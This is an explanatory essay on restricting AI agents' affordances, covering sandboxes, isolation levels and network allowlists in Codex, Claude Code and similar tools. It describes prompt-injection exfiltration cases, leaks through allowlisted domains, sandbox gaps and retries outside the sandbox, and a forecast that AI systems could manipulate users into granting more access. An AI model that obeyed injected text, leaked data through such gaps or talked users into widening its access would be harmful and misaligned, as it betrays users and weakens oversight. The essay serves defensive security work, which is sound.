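# Restrictions on AI agents that lasted: sandboxes, evaluations and release gates

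## What affordance restrictions are, and how to judge whether one held

An affordance restriction limits what an AI system can do in the world, such as run code, reach the internet or spend money, rather than what it knows or wants. Companies restrict affordances by confining a model's code to a closed environment, having a person approve risky steps, testing how much a model can accomplish alone before they release it, or declining to release it at all. Since 2023 the same companies have given language models browsers, programming tools and whole computers, and some limits disappeared within two years. Others still stand, but a few of those did not prevent what they were meant to prevent.

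*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) traces the term "affordance" to the psychologist James Gibson's work of 1979 and uses it for what a technology makes possible, or rules out, for a particular actor in a particular setting. The same model therefore has different affordances in different software. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applies the term to the AI system itself, meaning the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world. A model may have the skill to correspond with strangers by email, for example, but it cannot do so without an email account. The report separates affordances from permissions, which are the actions a system is authorised to take. An agent might be able to open and read a social media site but not be authorised to post. Limits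 on affordances and limits on permissions both narrow what the system can do, so both count as affordance restrictions.

### Agents and the barriers around them

A language model on its own only produces text. The text may contain useful instructions, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) notes that another process has to follow them. That process is the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions and tools and carries out its actions. A model in a harness can work as an agent, which the programmer Simon Willison defines in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025) as a model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. In the loop he describes, the model requests an action, the harness executes it and feeds the result back, and the model chooses its next step, until it meets a stopping condition.

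Most restrictions on an agent's actions are built into the harness or the computer it runs on, because a model cannot do what the surrounding software will not carry out. For the same reason, a safe model does not guarantee a safe agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* notes that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots, and lists sandboxing among the requirements for further progress.

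A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, processes and networks a program can reach. For agents, *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends a restricted view of the file system, bounded network access, and no access to passwords or keys unless someone explicitly grants it. If the agent can call a helper program outside the sandbox or communicate through an unfiltered channel, the sandbox no longer fully contains it. Network isolation, one part of sandboxing, blocks connections to the internet or to other internal systems. Where total isolation would make the agent useless, engineers often use an allowlist, which permits only the destinations or actions it names.

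These barriers have to cope with attackers as well as the agent's own mistakes. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a web page or a file, to make it act against its user. One defence is a classifier, a separate model that checks requests, outputs or actions and can block them. Classifiers are probabilistic and will miss some cases. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from May 2026, distinguishes training and classifiers, which shape what an agent tends to do, from the environment, which limits what it can reach. For example, a password that never enters the sandbox cannot leak out of it, no matter who tries to get it or how capable the model is.

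Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, often before public release. Much of this use happens out of public view, and the agents involved may have far wider affordances than the ones the company sells.

### The argument for restricting affordances, and its limits

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make the best-developed case for caring about affordances, although they do not ultimately rely on restricting them. They are concerned that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. They argue that a system needs three properties at once to be dangerous in this way: intelligence, meaning knowledge and the ability to reason with it; affordances; and goal-directedness, meaning a preference for one state of the world over another. A chess program, for example, prefers winning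 to losing, but a classifier trained only to match its data has no such preference.

If the danger requires all three properties, removing any one should prevent it. The paper makes a slightly weaker claim, that eliminating one would mitigate "most categories" of loss-of-control risk, and it treats each property as a matter of degree. Its example of lacking affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be brilliant and want many things but cannot act on the world.

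Restricting affordances is an unreliable safeguard on its own because affordances are a matter of degree, and a useful system always has some. A sandboxed system still exchanges messages with its operators, who can act. Even a machine that only answers questions affects the world through the people who use the answers; a published election forecast may shift the election. Internet access increases a system's affordances a great deal, and Bengio and colleagues warn against thinking of "only the internet" as a tight restriction, given what human hackers have managed and that the head of an organisation could now do the entire job remotely.

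They also doubt that people will keep these systems restricted. A user can turn a question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next, carrying out the answers with outside software and feeding back the results. This is more or less what a harness does. Competition between companies and between countries also favors more autonomous systems.

So they propose removing the goals. Their system, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that an answer is true and would have no preferences about the world to pursue. They also restrict its affordances to computing those probabilities, because they think safety measures need redundancy when the thing to avoid comes in degrees. The do-it-yourself agent is a problem for this design too, since a user could supply the missing goals as easily as the missing tools. They admit this, and answer it with further checks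 on the system's outputs and with regulation. The objection counts against relying on any single property, so it isn't specific to affordance restrictions.

Stix and colleagues have similar worries but reach the opposite conclusion, for now. They would like to regulate dangerous capabilities and tendencies directly, but researchers do not agree on which ones could lead to a loss of control, what smaller abilities make them up, or at what level they become critical. It is much easier to tell whether a system has an email account. An official or a company can already ask whether a task requires a given affordance, remove it if not, and cut the remaining permissions to the minimum. This approach seems right on practical grounds, though the safety it provides depends on people's continued willingness to forgo the benefits of looser restrictions. Stix and colleagues expect that willingness to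 run out, as expected economic gain leads people over time to give AI systems more affordances, more permissions and more sensitive work.

Two groups with different remedies therefore made much the same forecast, and part of it can already be compared with events.

### From chat to the desktop, 2023 to 2026

Until March 2023 ChatGPT could only produce text. On 23 March OpenAI announced plugins, including a browser that could retrieve pages but not submit forms, and a code interpreter in a sandbox without internet access, a limit that OpenAI called "the right initial tradeoff". In October 2024 Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* announced a public beta in which its model Claude looked at screenshots, moved a cursor and typed. Claude scored 14.9% on a benchmark of computer tasks where people generally score 70–75%, and the company argued that it was better to introduce the ability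 early, before models carried catastrophic risks. In January 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* announced an agent that typed, clicked and scrolled in its own browser. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described AI firms as "racing to free AI from the chat box". By July OpenAI had folded Operator into ChatGPT. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* introduced a feature that let Claude operate paying subscribers' own machines, including files, browser and developer tools, and by 3 April the feature had reached Windows. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused outright to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that its developers now gave such access routinely.

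AI agents went from a browser that could not submit a form to one that could order groceries in only 22 months. Pessimists who expected such restrictions to loosen have been right so far.

But a list of what companies granted is lopsided evidence, because it leaves out the conditions attached to each grant. Operator, for example, worked in its own browser. Claude takes direct control of a desktop only when it has no other interface to use, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026). Companies replaced flat refusals with narrower limits, but we can't tell from the dates alone whether those limits lasted or worked.

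### Kept and effective

Whether a restriction held depends on whether it was kept and whether it was effective. A restriction was kept if it is still in force, at least as the default. It was effective if, when someone tested it, it stopped what its makers intended it to stop.

A restriction can stay in force without achieving its purpose. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, launched with a rule that it must ask before it changes files, runs commands or uses the network. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But Anthropic also reports that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them, so the rule could remain in force while users supervised the agent less closely. The allowlist in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, is a clearer example.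 It was blocking unlisted destinations when data left through a listed one.

A restriction can also be loosened for reasons other than a security failure. Cowork at first ran the entire agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the user's real one, and no component could grant an exception. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop outside the virtual machine. It says it did this for reliability, because the whole product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, and it does not report that anything had escaped. The virtual machine still confines the code that the agent runs, so the loosening was only partial.

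Whether a restriction counts as effective depends heavily on how it was tested. If nobody has attacked it, its effectiveness is unknown, however many years it has been in place. A weak test can make a restriction look more effective than it is. Anthropic reports that on one prompt injection benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and around 5–6% of the time when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt. How well that model resists injection therefore depends on how persistent its attackers are. Effectiveness also depends on what the restriction is meant to prevent. A sandbox may protect a user's files from deletion but do nothing to keep their contents private, so a rating based on only one of these should say which.

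"Kept" is the looser standard, since a default counts even if many people switch it off. That is one reason to record who can lift a restriction. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command, and a tired user's click can be enough to let a command run unconfined. In companies that buy Cowork, administrators can decide which folders the agent may open. This difference could matter more as models improve. Stix and colleagues warn that advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances, and a limit that no user can lift is much less exposed to that kind of persuasion.

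A restriction's drawbacks are worth recording next to it, because forecasts that restrictions will erode are really forecasts about those drawbacks. OpenAI conceded in 2023 that cutting off the internet made its code sandbox less useful. Less obviously, the virtual machine that confined Claude in Cowork also kept out the security software that corporate customers use to monitor their computers. Some restrictions save users trouble. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a sandbox with network access off by default, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent could mostly work inside the sandbox without asking. Restrictions like this would probably last longer than those that only get in users' way.

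The remaining fact is whether software, a person, a promise or a law enforces the restriction. Software does not suffer from fatigue, but it has bugs and enforces exactly what its engineers wrote. A person can notice what the engineers did not foresee, but only while paying attention. A promise depends on the judgement of the company that made it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to ship its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the damage it could do, but the company already expected to release models of similar ability more broadly once safeguards matured. A law is harder for a company to revise, though it may affect the agent only indirectly. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, includes loss of control among the incidents that developers should identify, respond to and report, but it does not itself block an agent's network connections.

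## Sandboxes around the code an agent runs

Engineers used sandboxes to contain untrusted programs long before agents existed, and agents mostly reuse the same tools. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is a good example to study because its source code is public and its sandbox is on by default.

### One command in Codex

Suppose a user asks Codex to fix a failing test. The model's first step will probably be to run the test, which takes a shell command, a line of text that tells the computer to start a program. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes a message that the harness places before the user's request. It lists the folders Codex can write to, the state of network access and when to ask for permission. Before anything runs, the model outputs a request that names the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit.

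The harness fills in what the request leaves out, including environment settings and any extra permissions the user has granted for the current turn, according to *Codex Source Dive (V)*, a blogger's walkthrough of the code. A policy check then determines whether the command can run, needs approval or is forbidden.

Users and administrators can write their own rules for this check. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule matches the opening words of a command and attaches a decision: allow, prompt or forbid. "Allow" lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. It also splits simple chains of commands and checks each part, so a rule that allows the agent to add files to a project's history does not also allow a line that adds files and then wipes the disk. If a line has more complicated syntax, Codex applies its rules to the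 whole line.

Running the project's own test needs no special permission, so the harness starts it inside the sandbox, where the operating system enforces the limits. To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can refuse the request whatever the model was trying to do. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how the mechanism differs between systems. On a Mac, Codex runs the command under Seatbelt, Apple's built-in sandbox, with a profile that matches the user's chosen mode. On Linux it uses Bubblewrap, which gives a program a restricted view of the computer, and seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) found that Bubblewrap presents the entire disk as read-only, makes chosen folders writable again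 and cuts the program off from the computer's network connections. On Windows, OpenAI creates identities that only the sandbox uses, and file permissions determine what those identities can change. Any program the command starts inherits the same limits.

In December 2025, Codex on Linux relied on seccomp together with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts which files a process can open, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (2025). By July 2026, OpenAI had made Bubblewrap the main mechanism and kept Landlock as a fallback for compatibility. By default, commands could still write only to approved folders and still had no outgoing network access.

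The approved folders are the workspace (usually the project the user is working on) and some temporary folders. Even inside the workspace, Codex keeps the .git, .codex and .agents subfolders read-only when they exist. The .git folder can hold scripts that run automatically when the user saves work to the project's history, and .codex holds Codex's settings. An agent that could edit these files might later give itself or an attacker more access.

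This protection is incomplete, since ordinary project files can contain programs too. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that people or other tools may later run the agent's scripts outside the original sandbox. The sandbox also restricts reading much less than writing. On Linux at least, files elsewhere on the disk stay readable unless someone adds a rule to hide them, so keeping them private depends heavily on the block on network access.

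When the test finishes, the harness adds its output to the conversation and the model chooses the next step. If the sandbox blocked something, the harness reports the kind of block, such as a missing network permission or a protected folder. A vague error would be worse for both security and the user, because the model might treat the block as a bug and keep trying variations of the same command. If the operating system cannot enforce the selected policy, OpenAI's Codex refuses to run the command.

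These restrictions apply only to commands that go through Codex's own shell tool. Many users also connect outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that eight of the eleven systems examined by Barbaste and colleagues support. Codex does not sandbox those tools, which according to Bolin are responsible for their own guardrails.

### Levels of isolation

Codex's local sandbox is the lightest common form of isolation. The program runs on the user's own computer, under the same kernel as everything else. A container gives a program its own files and its own view of the system but still uses the host's kernel. gVisor adds a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program and handles most system calls, so far fewer reach the host's kernel. A virtual machine has its own complete operating system, and a program called a hypervisor divides the physical hardware between the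 virtual machine and the host.

| Level | Example | What it shares with the host | What a flaw could expose | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process rules | Codex or Claude Code on a user's computer | The kernel, and whatever files the rules leave open | The user's files and accounts, or the whole machine if the flaw is in the kernel | Very little delay |
| Container | OpenAI's ready-made container for Codex | The kernel | The host and its other containers | Time to start the container |
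| Container with gVisor | Code that Claude runs in the claude.ai chat product | The host's kernel, with gVisor in front of it | The host, though an attacker would usually have to get through gVisor first | Starting the container, plus extra work on system calls |
| Virtual machine | Claude Cowork | The hardware and the hypervisor | The host, if the flaw is in the hypervisor | Starting a complete operating system |

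Anthropic uses three of these levels in its products. It compares their overhead without giving timings, but the order is fairly clear. A virtual machine takes the longest to start. gVisor slows programs that open thousands of small files more than it slows long calculations. A few seconds at startup probably matter little to an agent that then works for an hour.

Other drawbacks seem to have influenced Anthropic's designs more than speed did. The company moved locally installed MCP tools out of Cowork's virtual machine because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine updated and sometimes had to communicate with programs on the host, such as databases. The tools now run like any other software on the user's computer, and administrators decide which ones to permit. The virtual machine, the strongest barrier in the table, therefore contains less of the product than it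 did at launch.

Stronger isolation also doesn't protect data that the user deliberately puts inside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that any sandbox with a network connection can leak what the agent can read, and any sandbox with a writable project folder lets the agent damage that project. This applies to virtual machines as much as to process rules. Cowork reduces the exposure by keeping passwords in the host's password store and giving the virtual machine access only to Claude's settings folder and the folders that the user selects. A folder can be read-only, fully writable, or writable with deletion switched off.

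Anthropic reports that the hypervisor, seccomp and gVisor have been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was a network filter it had built itself. Anthropic is assessing its own security here, and its assessment would not include undiscovered flaws. But the report is plausible, because well-funded attackers had been probing gVisor and seccomp since long before anyone ran agents in them, and Anthropic is candid about failures elsewhere. For example, between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three vulnerabilities in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had agreed to trust them. These arose because the harness did things in the wrong order, and did not require a sandbox to fail.

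In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with malicious instructions that looked like a routine task. With no isolation in place, Claude sent stored credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. Defences in the model had little to detect because the instructions came from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented this. With its usual settings, Claude Code's optional sandbox stops commands from connecting to unapproved addresses but leaves files outside the project readable.

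Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which announced that sandbox, explains why it needs both filesystem and network isolation. An agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read, and if it can change any file, it can tamper with its network controls. The paper also says that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Anthropic's later documentation more modestly describes isolation as a way to reduce the impact of a breach, which fits the evidence better.

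### Eleven agents compared at the level of source code

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven agent systems, most of them in versions from July 2026, and compared them along seven dimensions, including safety and permissions. Ten are coding agents, and the eleventh, OpenClaw, is a personal assistant that hands coding work to other agents. For Claude Code, they used source code that had circulated since March 2026, so the current product may differ. They did not attack the sandboxes, so they could tell which barriers exist but not how well they work.

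| System | Developer | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | OpenAI | Built in, for three operating systems |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Built in, for three operating systems |
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Optional sandbox, optional separate copy of the project |
| OpenHands | OpenHands | Containers or a remote machine |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Princeton and Stanford | Docker containers, among other options |
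| Hermes | Nous Research | Six interchangeable places to run code, some of them containers |
| Mistral Vibe | Mistral AI | Optional separate copy of the project |
| OpenCode | Anomaly | None, relies on rules about commands |
| Pi | earendil-works | None, by design |
| Aider | Community | None |
| OpenClaw | Community | None |

Three of the eleven agents come with a sandbox that uses the operating system's own protections. Three others rely on containers or other machines for isolation, and the remaining five do not isolate the processes they start. Mistral Vibe's separate copy of a project protects the main version from unwanted edits, but a command can still reach the rest of the computer.

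Some of these developers left the sandbox out on purpose. According to Pi's documentation, a partial sandbox inside the agent "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". That worry is reasonable, since so much of what Codex and Claude Code do happens outside their sandboxes. But it supports putting the whole agent in a container, which Pi leaves to the user. OpenCode relies on analysing commands. By default, it allows almost anything inside the project and asks before the agent touches folders outside the project or files that commonly hold passwords. When Hermes runs on the user's own machine, it checks commands against lists of dangerous patterns, twelve of which stay blocked even if the user turns approvals off.

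The work of building a sandbox explains only part of the difference. A native sandbox takes many thousands of lines of code, and when Barbaste and colleagues studied a smaller group in April 2026, the only two systems with sandboxes across operating systems were also the two largest. That pattern did not hold in the larger group, which includes Hermes and OpenCode, big projects whose developers put their effort elsewhere.

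So far, developers do not seem to avoid agents that lack a sandbox. In July 2026 OpenCode had about 184,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, more than any other dedicated coding agent. Hermes had reached about 212,000 within five months of its release. Stars measure interest rather than use, and cautious users may well run OpenCode inside a container.

An agent that lacks a sandbox can also get one from the program that manages it. In June 2026 the software company Databricks released Omnigent, a program that manages other companies' agents and puts a uniform operating-system sandbox around them. It can run Pi, OpenCode and Hermes, none of which has a built-in sandbox of this kind.

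### What is on by default

An agent may ship with its sandbox turned off, but the sandbox in OpenAI's Codex is on by default. In a folder under version control, where the user can usually undo changes, Codex recommends a mode that lets the agent edit files and run commands in the workspace without asking. In other folders, it recommends read-only access. In both cases, commands have no network access until someone enables it.

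Anthropic, by contrast, introduced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025 as an option, and a year later it was still off by default. When it is on, it covers shell commands and the programs they start, but Claude's tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow separate permission rules. There is no version for native Windows. If the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a Linux component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user or an administrator has chosen to make that an error. Codex refuses to run in that situation, which is safer but will annoy some people whose computers lack the right support.

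Claude Code may retry a command outside its sandbox if the command fails inside it. Depending on the settings, the user or a classifier has to approve the retry, or an existing rule may approve it automatically. Administrators can disable these retries and require the sandbox for everyone in an organisation, but the sandbox is off by default.

Barbaste and colleagues found a native sandbox in the code of Google's Gemini CLI, along with policies that specify which files a command can read or write and which internet hosts it can reach. Their comparison does not show whether the sandbox is on by default. Google ended the service for consumers on 18 June 2026 and replaced it with Antigravity CLI, though business customers kept access to Gemini CLI. Google has not published Antigravity CLI's source code, so outsiders cannot inspect its sandbox in the same way.

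Of these three sandboxes, only Codex's has clearly been kept. Claude Code's was never the default, but it has remained available for a year, and Anthropic has added ways for administrators to enforce it.

### Hosted sandboxes since Code Interpreter

Chat products have sandboxed code for longer and more consistently. ChatGPT's code interpreter, added in 2023, let the model run Python without internet access, with some temporary disk space and a session that lasted no longer than the conversation. Users could upload files for the model to work on and download the results. The code ran on OpenAI's computers, so a mistake could not delete anything on the user's computer.

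Current products still broadly follow the basic arrangement, with much more inside it. Anthropic's claude.ai can write and run code, generate files and call connectors, which link it to a user's other services. The code runs in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a file system that exists only for that session. OpenAI offers developers a hosted shell, in which a model proposes commands and OpenAI's service runs them.

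Coding agents brought larger jobs into the hosted sandbox, and these can need network access and credentials as well as a temporary disk. The cloud version of Codex divides each job into two phases. During setup, the container can use the network to install the software a project needs, and it can hold passwords or keys. OpenAI removes those secrets before the agent starts work, and the agent runs offline unless the user has enabled internet access. A web version of Claude Code, which Anthropic announced in October 2025, keeps the user's code-hosting credentials outside the sandbox. A separate service holds them, checks that the agent is sending its changes to the permitted branch of the project, and only then adds the credentials to the request.

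Companies have loosened limits on network access since 2023, at least as an option, but they still keep the code separate from the user's own computer and discard or reset the environment. They have a strong reason of their own to maintain this separation, because a sandbox failure would harm them directly. Anthropic describes its work on claude.ai as protecting its own infrastructure from the code and protecting customers from one another. No individual user can give up that protection for convenience.

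### Whether fewer interruptions explain why sandboxes lasted

A popular explanation for the survival of sandboxes on users' own computers is that they make agents more convenient. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says one reason to have a sandbox is that Codex can do routine work inside it without asking about every low-risk command. The best figure supporting this explanation is Anthropic's 84% fall in permission prompts. Anthropic also publishes a ready-made container that lets Claude Code run unattended.

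The 84% figure comes from the company that built the sandbox, and it counts prompts rather than completed work or prevented harm. It also compares the sandbox with a system that asks the user about most actions. Codex and Claude Code both let users turn off the prompts and the sandbox together, which avoids even more interruptions, so convenience alone doesn't favor a sandbox over having no restrictions.

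Claude Code's own default also fits the explanation poorly. Anthropic found that the sandbox greatly reduced permission prompts, but still did not turn it on for everyone. Compatibility is one likely reason, because there is no Windows version and Linux users may have to install extra components. Another likely reason is that Claude Code's auto mode, which uses a classifier to approve safer actions, now lets users get fewer prompts without accepting limits on file access.

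Sandboxes can also create interruptions by breaking legitimate work. In *Claude Code Sandbox*, the software firm makandra describes opening a channel between sandboxed commands and other programs on the computer so that the agent could run the firm's tests. This exposed more than the tests needed, but makandra accepted the risk and kept the weakened sandbox because otherwise Claude could not do its job properly or would have to run without the sandbox more often. One firm's notes are not enough to establish how common this is.

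Convenience explains more of why sandboxes lasted when someone other than the user sets the boundary. Anthropic did not think Cowork's users should have to judge shell commands, so it gave them a virtual machine that is always on. OpenAI (2026) lets its own staff choose between Codex's read-only and workspace modes but does not let them choose full access, which would remove the sandbox. It also interrupts them less by having a second model review many approval requests and by letting some common commands run outside the sandbox without approval.

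## Limits on internet access for deployed agents

Codex's sandbox leaves many files readable, so its network block is important, mainly as a defence against prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the cloud version of Codex, gives the example of a user who asks Codex to fix a bug that someone has described on GitHub. The description includes a script and a request to run it. If Codex complies, the script sends details of the user's latest change to a stranger's server.

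This kind of theft requires private data, hostile text and a way to send the data out. A coding agent needs access to the code, and any bug report, web page or package description it reads could contain hostile text. The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes*, which describes a trial by the university's software teams, warns that nobody can reliably guarantee that an agent will never follow such text. The remaining option is to restrict the agent's internet access, which it can often do without once it has the packages a project needs.

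### How companies limit an agent's connections

The simplest limit is to refuse every outgoing connection. Partial access usually requires a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays the agent's requests and can refuse them. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents under strict security settings, a firewall rejects any connection that does not go through the proxy, including those from programs the agent starts. The proxy allows requests to an allowlist of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web, and answers all other requests with a standard "forbidden" error.

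A proxy can also check the type, or method, of each web request the agent makes. A GET request asks for something such as a page or file, while a POST request usually submits data. Codex's cloud version can limit an agent to GET and two other methods, HEAD and OPTIONS, which ask for information about a page or server. In 2023, ChatGPT's first browser had a similar limit and could retrieve pages but not submit forms.

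Different agents may need different lists of permitted domains. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment in which research agents can access GitHub and a project tracker, and operations agents can access Slack and Telegram. These lists take work to maintain because the IP addresses behind a permitted domain can change and developers sometimes need a temporary exception.

Engineers also try to keep credentials out of the agent's reach. An audit in the same healthcare deployment found 12 API keys, which are passwords for software, in an ordinary settings file. The new design keeps keys in a separate container that the agent cannot read. Anthropic offers something similar for Claude Code in the cloud. It stores a user's key outside the virtual machine, and a proxy adds the key to requests after they leave the machine.

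With this arrangement, an attacker cannot steal the key but might still trick the agent into using it. Storing a key can also widen the agent's access, because a session can then reach that key's website even if the network setting would otherwise block it. Anthropic's separate proxy for GitHub seems to have become less strict. In October 2025 it checked that changes went to the permitted branch, but by November 2026 it no longer limited which branches an agent could update, and Anthropic told users to set such rules on GitHub.

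Finally, a company can limit when the connection is open, as OpenAI does with the online setup phase in Codex's cloud version. Claude Code's cloud version also has a setup script, and Anthropic saves a copy of the prepared disk for about a week. Later sessions start from that copy with the packages already installed.

### An agent that needs one package registry

A team using Codex's cloud version might want an agent to download JavaScript packages from the public npm registry and reach nothing else. The team could turn on internet access, choose the empty allowlist, add the registry's domain and permit only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests.

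| What the agent tries to do | What happens |
|---|---|
| Download a package from the registry | The proxy allows it |
| Publish a package to the registry | The proxy refuses, because publishing sends data with a forbidden method |
| Read a documentation site | The proxy refuses, because the site is not on the list |
| Send a file to an unfamiliar server | The proxy refuses for the same reason |
| Install a package that needs a further download from its maker's server | The package arrives, but the further download fails |

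Some data can still leave, because every request reveals something to the receiving server, if only what the agent asked for. A proxy that checks destinations and methods cannot detect whether an allowed request leaks a secret. The risk is probably small when the allowlist contains a single registry, since an attacker would also need a way to see what the registry receives. It grows when the list includes services where anyone can open an account.

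The lists companies supply contain many such services. Codex's "Common dependencies" preset has 71 domains, including GitHub and the main domains of Google and Microsoft. *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports that researchers have demonstrated data theft through domains on this preset and that the attacks still work. Anthropic's default list for Claude Code in the cloud includes broad entries for large hosting companies, where anyone can rent storage. Claude Cowork's allowlist failed in roughly this way.

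Allowlists work much better when the attacker's server is not on them. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested an agent that, without defences, followed hidden instructions and sent data out in every run. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced this to two-thirds of runs. With only a domain allowlist, the agent still tried to send data in every run, but the network blocked every attempt. A network limit can therefore work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. However, the attacker's domain was clearly outside the list, so the test provides little evidence about theft through a permitted site.

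Incoming data is also a risk, because a registry can deliver a malicious package. Codex's offline phase does not prevent this. Installation happens during setup, when the network is open and the container may hold secrets, so a malicious package could do damage before the agent starts.

The Cambridge teams try to keep their lists short. They use sandboxes from the software company Docker, which offers a choice of open access, a "balanced" allowlist of common development services, or no access by default. The teams start with the balanced list and store any additions in a file next to the project's code, so a colleague can review a new domain as they would a code change. If the sandbox blocks a request, the engineer can look up the reason in a log.

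Such reviews are useful because whoever writes the list can make mistakes. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed the rules' author was honest and did not address errors in the rules. Only one of the 39 was mainly about controlling outgoing connections, which is surprisingly few given how many products rely on this limit.

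### Codex's internet setting since May 2025

When OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025, the agent had no internet access while it worked. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), it could use only the code a user provided and the packages the user's setup script had installed.

Eighteen days later, on 3 June, OpenAI let users turn internet access on. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that access would stay off by default and that users would enable it for specific environments and choose the permitted domains. It also reported that the Plus, Pro and Team plans would get the option before Enterprise. Willison thought the combination of access being off by default and an allowlist looked sensible.

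Around the end of June, the internet access setting disappeared for several Codex users, who complained in a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Codex missing internet access controls*. One said internet access was the only reason they used Codex instead of its competitors. A few complaints can't establish how common that view was, but they are evidence that keeping internet access off by default made Codex less useful to some users.

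OpenAI nevertheless kept internet access off unless a user enables it, according to its documentation from May 2026 and *智能体互联网访问*, the Chinese version from September 2026. This default had by then lasted at least 16 months, compared with less than three weeks for the absolute ban.

The local version of Codex also keeps commands offline by default, but it has had web search turned on since January 2026. The results normally come from OpenAI's stored index of the web, so the agent can read about a software library while its commands stay offline. If a user gives Codex full access to the computer, search switches to live results by default.

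Turning on the network is also riskier in the local version. In the cloud, the user must choose an allowlist policy, which can allow every domain. On a user's own computer, turning on the network gives commands unrestricted access unless the user also turns on a separate proxy feature.

### Other coding agents and code-execution tools

OpenAI's closed default is stricter than those of two similar agents. The table compares the standard settings for the code that an agent runs.

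| Product | Default internet access | What users can change |
|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud | None after setup | Permit chosen domains or all domains |
| Claude Code in the cloud | An allowlist that includes package registries | Block the list, add domains or allow full access |
| GitHub Copilot's cloud agent | A recommended allowlist | Add domains, drop the list or disable the firewall |
| Claude's chat apps on individual plans | Approved package sources | Turn network access on or off |

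GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025) introduced internet access settings for Copilot in July, about six weeks after OpenAI introduced its own. If Copilot's firewall blocks a request, the agent adds a warning to the proposed code change so the user can see what was blocked. GitHub says it uses the firewall because malicious instructions or unexpected behaviour could leak code, the same reason OpenAI gives for turning internet access off by default.

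The code-execution tools that Anthropic and Google offer to developers are more restricted. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a container with no internet access, in which Claude can use only the libraries Anthropic has installed. According to Google Cloud's *Code execution*, Gemini also has a fixed set of Python libraries, and users cannot install their own. Google's agent platform has a separate sandbox, which has no network access according to Google Cloud's *Code Execution*. These tools mostly do calculations and data analysis, for which a fixed set of libraries is often enough, whereas a coding agent has to work with whatever its user's project requires.

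Claude's chat apps are less restricted than Anthropic's tool for developers, even though both run code in a container. According to Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude*, individual users can access approved package sources by default, while new Enterprise customers start with network access off. The page gives conflicting defaults for the Team plan.

A prompt injection can make an agent send data out, and Anthropic writes there that disabling network access "eliminates this risk entirely". But it also notes that MCP connections to outside services keep working whatever the network setting. In Claude Code's cloud version, traffic to connected services and to GitHub also bypasses the allowlist. An administrator who wants to stop data from leaving therefore has to check those connections separately.

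### Agents that have to browse

A browsing agent needs to visit pages its designers have never heard of, so a closed network or a short allowlist would defeat its purpose. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, recommends denying outgoing connections by default for agents in general, and using a proxy that filters web traffic by domain and content type for those that browse. Even with a proxy, the agent still reads text written by strangers, and companies have several ways to limit its effect on the agent.

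One way to limit an agent's internet access is to give it stored copies of pages, as Codex's web search does. The agent does not contact the original site, so the site cannot collect data from the agent's visit, and an attacker has to get malicious text into the stored copy beforehand. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Stored pages suit research, but an agent cannot use them to buy a train ticket or check whether a shop has something in stock now.

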